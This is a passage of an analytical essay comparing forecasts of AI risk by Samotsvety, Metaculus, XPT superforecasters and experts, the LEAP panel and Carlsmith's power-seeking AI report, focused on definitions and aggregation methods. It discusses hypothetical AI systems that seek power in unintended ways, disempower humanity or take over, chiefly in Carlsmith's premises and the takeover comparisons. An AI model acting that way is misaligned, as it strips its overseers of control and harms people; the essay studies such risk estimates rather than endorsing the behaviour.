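The definition of AGI had also changed, though the post doesn't list this among its reasons. In January, AGI meant a system that could pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine and its human rivals try to prove they are human. The rivals had to be in the top 5% for general knowledge and have access to experts. To pass, the AI had to seem more human than at least a third of its rivals to at least half the judges. An AI could plausibly pass this test years before AI transformed the economy, so part of the apparent shift may come from a definition that was easier to meet. But Samotsvety pointed out that judges might still be able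 to identify an AI long after it had become enormously valuable, and told the forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

Two of the eight forecasters added that AGI had only an 80 to 90% chance of ever arriving, because some other irrecoverable catastrophe might come first. The condition on the 2022 takeover question therefore mattered for at least these two.

The January survey had no question about risk. If the 38% from September still held and one ignored the change of definition, the new dates would put the implied risk from AGI by 2070 at 24–31%, up from 12–28%. But members may also have changed their minds about how dangerous AGI would be.

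### A million deaths within ten years

In October 2024, seven forecasters from the team estimated the chance that each calamity on a long list would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the following ten. They gave AI 10%, with a range of 1 to 40%, compared with 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, and 21% for "the unexpected".

The 10% forecast does not represent a fall from 25%, because the two forecasts cover different events and periods. The 10% question required a million deaths, about one eight-hundredth of the toll needed for an AI catastrophe as defined earlier, and covered ten years rather than the rest of the century. A bloodless takeover would not count, but a war fought with AI weapons might. So might a biological weapon that an AI invented and a government used in a world war, which Samotsvety would have counted under AI, biological weapons and world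 war. Some forecasters were unsure whether a war that AI caused belonged in the AI category, so the forecasters may have been answering slightly different questions.

This time Samotsvety did publish the individual forecasts for AI. There were six, and they show how much the combining method can matter:

| Forecasts of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, all six (the published figure) | 9.7% |
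| Geometric mean of odds, without the highest and lowest | 11.0% |
| Plain average | 17.3% |

Two of the six forecasters thought such a disaster very unlikely, and two put its chance above one in three. Only one gave an estimate that matches the published 10%.

The forecasters' brief comments partly explain why they differed. One put the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at about 40%. This forecaster gave a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year, counting AI-powered wars, if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it didn't. Together these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, which matches the highest forecast on the list. Another wrote of swinging between 0.2% and 20% and wondered about taking the geometric average, which would be about 2%, also on the list. Because that forecaster's estimate varied a hundredfold, the 2% wouldn't reflect a firm belief, and the decimal place in the published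 9.7% is hardly justified.

As of February 2026, the October 2024 post was still the newest listed on Samotsvety's website, and no post after September 2022 repeated the takeover question. The 25% forecast therefore predates the release of ChatGPT, and the same eleven people might not give the same number now.

Some members have kept forecasting at Sentinel, an organisation that watches for global catastrophes and describes its forecasting team as drawn from Samotsvety's best. In April 2026, its forecasters considered the risk of cyberattacks after Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous to release. Nuño Sempere, who publishes Sentinel's weekly newsletter, reported a 14% chance, with a range of 5 to 25%, that a cyberattack or hacking campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage by 20 April 2027 (Sempere, 2026). The forecasters gave a 1.6% chance to one that would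 make the American stock market fall by at least 27% within ten trading days. These events are much smaller than a takeover, but their deadline is close enough for people to check the forecasts.

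## What Metaculus questions imply about AI catastrophe

People who cite Samotsvety's forecasts as a sign that AI is dangerous often mention Metaculus too. The Metaculus figure they quote usually comes from multiplying the answers to several separate questions, which different people answered over several years, so nobody forecast that figure directly.

### The Ragnarök series

In October 2018 a Metaculus user called Tamay began a set of questions about disasters that would kill a large share of humanity, named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse mythology. Three of them together give a figure for AI:

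1. Will the human population fall by at least 10% within five years or less at some point before 2100?
2. If such a catastrophe happens, will AI be the cause?
3. If AI causes a catastrophe, will it reduce the population by at least 95%?

Multiplying the first two answers gives a forecast of AI catastrophe in nearly the sense defined earlier, except that the series counts the net fall in population, so births partly offset deaths. Multiplying the result by the third answer gives a forecast of a 95% loss over up to 25 years, which *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), by the series' author, calls "(near) extinction". That loss would still leave about 400 million people alive, 80,000 times the threshold for AI extinction.

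The latest answer to *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) is 35%, from 413 forecasters. In June 2026 Metaculus showed 25% for AI as the cause, from 468 forecasters, and 30% for the 95% loss, from 329. So the implied risks are:

AI catastrophe: 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 8.8%

AI near-extinction: 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6%

These figures are products of medians, and the forecasters disagree widely. When 398 people had answered the 10% question, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 10% to 60%. On the question of whether AI would be the cause, the middle half ran from 10% to 50% when 415 people had answered. Someone at the top of both ranges would give AI catastrophe a 30% chance, compared with 1% for someone at the bottom of both.

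### How the answers have moved

Saved copies of the question pages show how the answers changed. The table orders them by the number of forecasters (in brackets), because a copy may be older than its save date suggests.

| Question | Community prediction, earliest to latest |
|---|---|
| 10% fall in population | 30% (347), 35% (368), 35% (398), 35% (413) |
| AI as the cause | 35% (368), 36.9% (380), 30% (384), 25% (415), 25% (468) |
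| 95% loss, if AI is the cause | 68% (226), 57% (230), 45% (241), 30% (329) |

The forecast on the 95% loss question fell by 11 percentage points while only four new forecasters joined, and by 23 points while fifteen joined. The forecast on the question of AI as the cause fell by almost seven points while four joined.

So few people could hardly have moved a simple median that far. When Metaculus had 230 forecasters on the 95% question, the middle half of them, about 115 people, had answers spread between 24% and 88%, or fewer than two people per percentage point. Four newcomers with very low forecasts would move the median down by two places, or about one point if the answers were evenly spread. Fifteen would move it down by about four points. The rest of the fall must have come from earlier forecasters changing their minds, or from Metaculus giving recent forecasts more weight. Either way,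 a few dozen active users can largely determine an answer that appears to come from hundreds.

Around October 2024, a single Metaculus page showed 30% for the 10% population fall, 37% for AI as the cause and 68% for the 95% loss. Those forecasts implied an 11% chance of AI catastrophe and a 7.5% chance of near-extinction. The implied chance of catastrophe has since fallen only to 8.8%, but that of near-extinction has fallen by almost two thirds. Most of that drop comes from the 95% question, which fell to 22% by around August 2025 and has since risen to 30%.

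Metaculus users still regard AI as unusually deadly compared with other causes of catastrophe. A group of 166 forecasters gave only a 7% chance that a biological catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the human population by 95%. AI can therefore account for a quarter of the expected catastrophes but a much larger share of the near-extinctions.

### The direct question on human extinction

Metaculus also has a simpler and much more popular question, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). About 1,800 people have answered it, and the community prediction is 1%, up from earlier readings of 0.3% and 0.5%. It seems odd at first that this estimate for extinction from any cause is lower than the platform's 2.6% for near-extinction from AI alone.

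The two figures may be consistent because they measure different events, and a population that falls by 95% can recover. *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* (2021) has had answers of 22% and 29%, both from 44 forecasters. Multiplying the 2.6% by these gives an extinction risk through AI of roughly 0.6 to 0.8%, which is below the total of 1%. This calculation may understate the risk a little, since survivors would probably face worse odds against a hostile AI than after a pandemic that had ended.

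The answers were much harder to reconcile in late 2024. The 7.5% chance of near-extinction, multiplied by 22%, implied a 1.7% risk of extinction from AI alone, more than three times the highest earlier reading for all causes. To believe both answers, a forecaster would have had to think AI would almost never kill the last 5% of humanity.

Other answers on the platform still conflict. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), posted by the user lbiii, uses the same event that the XPT used for AI extinction. Its forecast is 2%, twice the figure for extinction from all causes. A population of fewer than 5,000 isn't quite extinct, but the two forecasts are consistent only if humanity survives in at least half of such cases, which few people would expect. Similarly, 142 forecasters give a 2% chance in will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*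 (2024). The platform's forecasters also give about a 75% chance that the first general AI system arrives by June 2041. Together, these forecasts imply at least a 1.5% chance of extinction by the middle of the century.

Different people answered each question, so no single forecaster necessarily holds these inconsistent beliefs. The AI extinction question has 76 forecasters and the general extinction question has about 1,800, so the 2% may come from people who think about AI more than the typical user does. Some users have also joked that forecasting a low chance of extinction is safe, since nobody would be left to penalize them if they were wrong.

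An implied risk may also be too high if the probabilities for different causes add up to more than 100%. At one time the community's answers for seven possible causes of a global catastrophe added up to 132%, with AI at 34%. Part of the excess could be legitimate, because a nuclear war started by an AI system might count under both headings, and the century could contain more than one catastrophe. But if each catastrophe has only one main cause, the answers should add up to 100%. In that case, scaling them down would have reduced AI's share to about 26%, and an implied risk based on the unscaled answer would have been about a third too high.

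The median can also hide disagreement among forecasters. When lbiii's question had 44 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%, which implies that the upper half of the forecasts averaged at least 37%. A large minority therefore gave probabilities at least as high as Samotsvety's 25%, and the group's mean was close to that figure, although the two forecasts cover different events.

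### Forecasts weighted by track record

Many published figures from the Ragnarök series come from the "Metaculus prediction" rather than the community prediction. The Metaculus prediction also combined users' forecasts, but it gave more weight to users with good records. Visitors could see it on open questions only if they had enough standing on the site and spent some of its virtual currency.

Tamay, in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, used these weighted forecasts to estimate the total risk of near-extinction. For each cause, the calculation multiplies the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that this cause is responsible and the chance of a 95% loss, and then it adds the results:

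P(near-extinction) = Σ P(catastrophe) × P(cause | catastrophe) × P(95% loss | catastrophe from that cause)

The chance of any global catastrophe was 18% and the chance of near-extinction was 3.7%. AI accounted for 2.6 of those 3.7 percentage points. Adding up the probabilities for each cause assumes that no two causes would both lead to near-extinction, but this matters little when the probabilities are so low. When Tamay treated the causes as independent instead, the total fell only from 3.67% to 3.64%.

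Between June 2022 and September 2023, the weighted forecasts rose from 3.06% to 6.16% for AI catastrophe and from 1.56% to 3.39% for AI near-extinction, according to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. The Metaculus figures that Hadshar set beside the XPT results, 3.99% and 1.9%, fall within these ranges, so they were probably weighted forecasts too. Comparing the 3.99% with the latest 8.8% therefore doesn't show that Metaculus users have become twice as worried.

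The weighting tended to produce lower forecasts. In the comments on the same post, one reader compared a community prediction of 24% for a catastrophe from any cause with weighted forecasts for the separate causes, which added up to about 14%. A person who worked with Metaculus confirmed that the weighted forecast on the general question was above 14% but below the community's. Users with better records may have been less worried. But the method also pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100% when many strong forecasters agreed, which would lower a small probability even if those users' estimates were no lower than anyone else's.

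### Is Metaculus among the high estimates?

The comparison depends on which of the platform's numbers one uses. All the figures below are for 2100.

| Group | AI catastrophe | 95% loss from AI | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | – | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, probably weighted, quoted by Hadshar | 3.99% | 1.9% | – |
| Metaculus community, latest found | 8.8% | 2.6% | 2% |
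| XPT domain experts, 2022 | 12% | – | 3% |

The 1.9% that Hadshar listed under extinction is five times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it is for a 95% loss of population, a much easier threshold to meet than the superforecasters' threshold of a population below 5,000. On AI catastrophe, where the definitions nearly match, the Metaculus figure was less than twice the superforecasters'. The latest community figure is about four times theirs, but theirs dates from 2022 and is a direct forecast, while the community figure is the product of two medians.

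Metaculus forecasts therefore fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. They are useful evidence that another large group with a good short-range record was more worried than the median superforecaster. But they differ greatly from Samotsvety's forecasts, so citing the two together as if they agreed is misleading.

A reader noticed this difference as soon as Samotsvety published its 25% takeover forecast in 2022, and asked why it was an order of magnitude higher than the Metaculus estimate of "2-2.5%". The reader linked to a summary of the Ragnarök results but didn't specify which event the estimate covered. Weighted forecasts of AI near-extinction have ranged from about 1.6% to 3.4%, so the estimate probably referred to near-extinction too. If so, the reader was comparing the chance that AI kills nearly everyone with the chance that AI takes control, whether or not anyone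 dies.

Using the Metaculus figure for AI catastrophe narrows the gap only slightly. The weighted figure from June 2022 was about 3%, an eighth of Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover. Both could be right if only one takeover in eight killed a tenth of humanity within five years, and if AI caused no such catastrophe in any other way. That is possible, but many people who expect a takeover also expect it to be deadly, so some of the gap probably reflects real disagreement. With the latest community figure of 8.8%, about one takeover in three would have to be that deadly, which is easier to believe.

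### Small select groups and large open crowds

Lifland replied that people should give little weight to Metaculus on AI risk, mainly because the platform encourages users to make very shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. His other reason was that the combined forecast comes from anyone who makes an account rather than from a select group of high performers.

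The changes in the crowd's answer to the 95% question support the complaint that its forecasts are shallow. If most of the crowd had settled views based on careful work, its answer would be unlikely to fall by 11 points while four people joined. However, Lifland's standard for serious work is familiarity with one report that argues for taking the danger seriously. People who are unimpressed by the argument early on may never finish the report, so those who do could lean towards high estimates for reasons other than diligence.

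Lifland pointed out that the weighted forecast had barely outperformed the ordinary community forecast, so it may not answer the complaint about open membership. On yes/no questions, its average log score (another accuracy measure, on which higher is better) was 0.438 at resolution, against 0.426 for the community forecast. Averaged over the time the questions were open, the scores were 0.280 and 0.261.

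Because the two ways of combining Metaculus forecasts were almost equally accurate on resolved questions, their track records are little help in choosing between the risk figures they imply. At one point the community's answers implied about a 12% chance of near-extinction from all causes, while the weighted answers implied less than 4%.

There is still a reasonable case for paying attention to the crowd. *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that if superforecasters deserve deference because of their record, so does Metaculus, which has also done well on AI questions. Tamay shares the doubts about whether this skill extends to forecasts decades ahead, and adds that people worried about catastrophe may be more likely to answer. But Tamay considers cleverly combining hundreds of good forecasters' predictions one of the best cheap methods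 available, and so thinks the result is worth taking "at least somewhat seriously".

A large crowd of strangers is also less likely to share the blind spots of one social circle. Samotsvety's members had discussed the same report together, and some had joined through social connections. The crowd may well share the blind spots of people who use forecasting sites, however.

A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* offered another defence of Metaculus, while warning readers not to defer to it blindly. The commenter argued that Metaculus is unusually public and quantifies everything, so its mistakes are easy to find, while other sources may have larger mistakes that nobody can see. Apart from Lifland's own estimate and reasoning, for example, Samotsvety published only combined takeover forecasts and a range, which are not enough to check whether its members' beliefs about AI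 are consistent.

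## Comparison with the superforecasters of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT left a fuller record than Samotsvety's survey, including written rationales and a public file of individual forecasts. XPT participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, about seven weeks after Samotsvety published its forecasts, so both groups had much the same public evidence. The difference between their forecasts must therefore come from the questions, the methods of combining answers, or the forecasters' judgement.

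### How the tournament worked

The tournament began in June 2022. Of its 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in long-run risks generally. Hadshar's summary swaps the number of experts with the number of superforecasters. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they could read another team's arguments.

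Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because feedback is so slow. For every forecast beyond 2030, the organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but were scored only on their predictions of others' answers.

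Suppose a superforecaster thought AI extinction had a 5% chance, but correctly predicted that the other superforecasters would say about 0.4% and the experts about 3%. Reporting the 5% would not lower their score, and the two predictions would earn an excellent one. The scheme rewarded people for predicting other participants' views, but did not directly reward them for making accurate forecasts of their own.

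These were the median forecasts for AI, where "domain experts" means the AI specialists:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

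Some figures differ slightly because they come from subsets of these superforecasters. For example, among the 78 who answered a survey after the tournament, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%.

The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, giving it a 4% chance, almost twice their figure for AI. But they gave nuclear extinction a 0.074% chance, a fifth of their figure for AI extinction. Going by these medians, they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

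### The estimates side by side

The next table adds Samotsvety's forecasts, the Metaculus figure and some newer estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest of these, which come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Condition | Date | Combined by | Estimate |
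|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | No catastrophe before APS AI | Sept 2022 | Trimmed geometric mean of odds | 25% |
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | Sept 2022 | Trimmed geometric mean of odds | 38% |
| XPT superforecasters | AI extinction | 2100 | None | Oct 2022 | Median | 0.38% |
| XPT superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 2100 | None | Oct 2022 | Median | 2.13% |
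| XPT superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | AGI by 2070 | After Oct 2022 | Median | 1% |
| XPT superforecasters | Human extinction | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | After Oct 2022 | Median | 3% |
| XPT domain experts | AI extinction | 2100 | None | Oct 2022 | Median | 3% |
| XPT domain experts | AI catastrophe | 2100 | None | Oct 2022 | Median | 12% |
| XPT domain experts | Human extinction | 2100 | AGI by 2070 | After Oct 2022 | Median | 6% |
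| Samotsvety | AI kills over a million people in one year | Oct 2034 | None | Oct 2024 | Geometric mean of odds | 10% |
| Metaculus community | AI catastrophe | 2100 | None | Up to June 2026 | Product of two medians | 8.8% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | May–June 2026 | Median | 2% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | May–June 2026 | Median | 10% |

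### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

Samotsvety's 25% is about 66 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction, but only about 12 times their 2.13% for AI catastrophe. The same superforecasters gave both answers in the same month, and the gap differs more than fivefold depending on which answer is quoted. The XPT's domain experts gave 12% for catastrophe, about half Samotsvety's figure.

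Catastrophe is a better match for takeover than extinction is, because some of the superforecasters' reasons for doubting extinction hardly bear on whether AI systems could seize power. One good argument against extinction being likely, from the team rationales that Hadshar summarizes, is that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. Other arguments count against both extinction and takeover, such as the prediction that people will see the danger of giving AI control over critical systems and refuse to do it.

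The condition on Samotsvety's forecast makes little difference to this comparison. The superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of one from AI, which leaves about 7% for everything else. If all of those other catastrophes came before advanced AI and prevented a takeover, Samotsvety's 25% would fall to about 23%.

But the factor of 12 still compares different events, since takeovers and AI catastrophes can each happen without the other. One reader of a later study by the institute, for example, expected a typical AI takeover to come with a massively expanding economy, and expected whoever was in power to keep some people around. The two risks are related like this:

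P(takeover) = P(AI catastrophe) × (share of AI catastrophes that are takeovers) ÷ (share of takeovers that kill over 10% of people)

Nobody asked the XPT superforecasters for either share. Three invented pairs of answers show how much depends on them.

| Assumption | Takeover risk implied by 2.13% | Samotsvety's 25% as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All AI catastrophes are takeovers; a quarter of takeovers are that deadly | 8.5% | 3 |
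| Half of AI catastrophes are takeovers; half of takeovers are that deadly | 2.1% | 12 |
| A quarter of AI catastrophes are takeovers; all takeovers are that deadly | 0.5% | 47 |

The factor of 12 is correct only if the two shares are equal. The gap is larger for someone who thinks of AI mainly as a weapon used by humans, and smaller for someone who expects AI to take control without killing many people.

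### If AGI arrives by 2070

One question in the survey after the tournament matches one of Samotsvety's unusually well. Participants had to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, with AGI defined almost as in the Future Fund's definition, which Samotsvety had used. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200.

Samotsvety's 38% for an existential catastrophe has the same condition but no deadline for the catastrophe, so the 3% is the fairer comparison. The 38% is about 13 times as high, though the two forecasts are still for different events.

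Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume AGI. The increase may be due to wording, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asks for the probability of "human extinction" without mentioning AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction by 2100 from all causes. If they took the follow-up question literally, the assumption of AGI barely changed their estimate. It made a large difference only if they took the question to be about AI, as Hadshar does. Either way, the 1% and 3% are upper limits on the AI risk they had in mind.

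In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, while Samotsvety's answers put the chance between 32% and 73%, or 2.5 to 5.6 times as high. Much of the 2022 disagreement about danger was therefore about whether the dangerous technology would exist in time.

On a separate XPT question with its own definition of "advanced AI", the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that it would exist by 2060. The group therefore seems either fairly confident or very doubtful about AI progress, depending on which question and definition one cites.

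### What the medians hide

A median depends only on the middle of a group. If the most worried tenth of the superforecasters had all switched from 5% to 95%, the median would have stayed at 0.38%, while the average would have risen by nine percentage points.

On the question about AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but at the first stage one of them answered 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone brings the average to at least 0.25%, about 2,500 times the median. It would be as misleading to say that the group believed 0.25%, since almost none of them did, as to say that they all considered the risk negligible.

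*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) gives summary figures for the pooled forecasts of 163 participants, slightly more than half of whom were superforecasters. Grilo expressed the forecasts as annual risks. The figures below convert these back to total risks for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, using 1 − (1 − annual risk)^78.

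| All participants who answered, excluding zeros | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0001% |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 0.4% |
| Median | 1.0% |
| Average | at most 8.9% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |

About eight people gave 37% or more, and the highest forecast works out to 92%. The average is an upper limit because converting an average of annual risks slightly exaggerates the effect of the highest forecasts.

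Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo excluded these answers as unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely certain that AI won't cause extinction, and suggested that these forecasters probably meant an astronomically low risk. Including even one zero would also have made the whole group's geometric mean of odds zero, because that mean is calculated from the product of the odds.

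Samotsvety's 25% is a trimmed geometric mean of odds, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is a median. Using the same method for both doesn't reliably shrink the gap. With the untrimmed geometric mean of odds, Samotsvety's figure is about 27% and the pooled XPT figure about 0.4%, a ratio of more than 60. With plain averages, Samotsvety's figure is probably 29% or somewhat more and the pooled XPT figure at most 8.9%, so the ratio could be as low as just over three. Both ratios compare Samotsvety's forecasts of takeover with XPT forecasts of extinction, and the XPT figures include experts, who were more worried than the superforecasters.

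The method matters so much because the XPT forecasts varied much more than Samotsvety's. In the XPT, the 95th percentile was several hundred thousand times the 5th. In Samotsvety's takeover survey, the highest answer was about 30 times the lowest, which was 3%, so the survey had none of the tiny probabilities that pull a geometric mean of odds towards zero. A small minority of XPT participants were as worried as Samotsvety's members.

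Plain averages give the very worried minority much more influence. If the highest answers came from carelessness or from difficulty with small probabilities, a few mistakes would dominate the average. This is a realistic possibility. When the institute asked the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand, far more than the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters.

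### Superforecasters in 2026

Superforecasters on LEAP now expect AGI much sooner than those in the XPT did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and the median arrival year, if AGI is developed, was 2047. These answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, whereas XPT superforecasters in 2022 gave a 13% chance by 2070.

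Part of the rise comes from an easier definition. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. A system could meet that standard even if it couldn't lay bricks or care for patients, whereas the 2022 definition required AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much. More than half of the LEAP panelists would also have to agree that AGI existed, which could delay the date somewhat.

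Even so, the change of definition is unlikely to explain everything, because the same panel also raised its estimate of AI's impact on a question whose wording stayed the same. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise. The superforecasters also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

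The superforecasters have therefore come close to Samotsvety on the arrival of AGI, to which Samotsvety gave an 81% chance by 2100 in a January 2023 forecast that used another definition. They may not have come as close on danger, since forecasters can expect AI to have a bigger impact and also expect that impact to be good. Among LEAP participants, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 57.5% of the experts thought AI would benefit the United States over the next 20 years.

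LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a direct question about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians only for the experts, whose median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Even the 10% is below the 12% that the XPT's domain experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. This casts doubt on the idea that expert opinion has been moving steadily towards Samotsvety's 25%, but it isn't evidence that individual experts have become less worried, because LEAP's experts are a different group.

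The two conditions are also looser than they sound. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance, but a reader pointed out that the survey had asked which scenario would best match reality. Reality could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others and still fall well short of it. If Wave 9 respondents understood the conditions this way, the 10% covers some futures less dramatic than the description suggests.

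The summary does give the superforecasters' median for a much smaller disaster: a 70% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts said 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not complacent about AI in general. But an AI catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, and a software error in a power grid could easily cause the smaller event without making a catastrophe any more likely.

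There is thus good evidence that superforecasters have moved towards the high estimates on timing, but no published median shows that they have done so on catastrophe. Their Wave 8 answers imply a chance of AGI by 2070 of between 40% and 80%, three to six times the 13% they gave in 2022. If all of the danger came from AGI, and they still thought AGI as dangerous as they did then, their 2.13% for AI catastrophe would rise to roughly 7% to 13%. The true figure would be lower, because Wave 8 used an easier definition of AGI. If superforecasters still put the chance of catastrophe near 2%, they must either think AGI less dangerous than they did in 2022 or never have thought that most of the danger depended on it.

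### How much of the gap is wording?

The wording of the question accounts for a large part of the gap when it is measured as a ratio, because replacing "extinction" with "catastrophe" cuts the factor from 66 to 12. In percentage points, the same change closes less than two of almost 25 points.

The ratio of 66 can be roughly divided into three factors. Extinction is a narrower event than catastrophe, which accounts for a factor of between five and six. Samotsvety thought AGI was about four times as likely to arrive by 2070, taking the middle of its range. Dividing 66 by both leaves a factor of about three for disagreement over how dangerous AGI would be once it existed. This factor is the least certain because it includes any error in the other two, including the unknown difference between a takeover and a catastrophe.

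The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study of two groups of 11 people, one sceptical of AI risk and one concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the 32-fold difference is larger than one would expect between two ordinary groups of forecasters. But both groups forecast the same event by the same deadline, so none of the difference comes from comparing forecasts of an AI takeover with forecasts of mass deaths.

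## Skilled forecasters who studied the same arguments and still disagreed

One possible explanation for the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters is that Samotsvety's members had studied the case for AI risk and most superforecasters hadn't. There was a rough test of this idea in 2022, when Good Judgment Inc asked a panel of superforecasters to review Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Samotsvety was discussing the same report in its weekly meetings at the time.

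### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the worry into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

1. **Timelines**: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, where "advanced" means beating the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. 65%.
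2. **Incentives**: there are strong incentives to build such systems. 80%.
3. **Alignment difficulty**: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive enough to use. 40%.
4. **High-impact failures**: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%.
5. **Disempowerment**: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40%.
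6. **Catastrophe**: that loss is an existential catastrophe. 95%.

Multiplying the six gives the overall risk:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith was unsure of this number, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The product ranged from 1% with optimistic inputs to 40% with pessimistic ones. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

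A chain of premises can also bias the answer. Many people hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, and this has a large effect over six premises. Six answers of 95% multiply to 74%, but six answers of 80% multiply to 26%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland of Samotsvety argues that lasting safety requires a world in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity, but that the premises lead readers to think about whether one particular system or group of systems would do it. Carlsmith accepted that such a world is necessary and that his report could have stressed it more. He objected to Lifland's broader proposal to estimate the chance of reaching a good future, because that would include human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. His report also includes a three-premise version, which again comes to about 5%, though he admits that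 he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### The Good Judgment review

The Future Fund, which had also asked Samotsvety for forecasts, started the superforecaster project. After FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding with a $231,000 contract.

The review ran from August to October 2022. Of the 21 superforecasters on the panel, ten were labelled AI experts and eleven non-experts. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another's views, and some who hadn't written reviews added forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final update in May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4.

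Carlsmith (2023) compares the panel's final medians with his own answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table also includes the panel's first medians and the answers from Lifland's review.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, Sept 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
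| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 80% |
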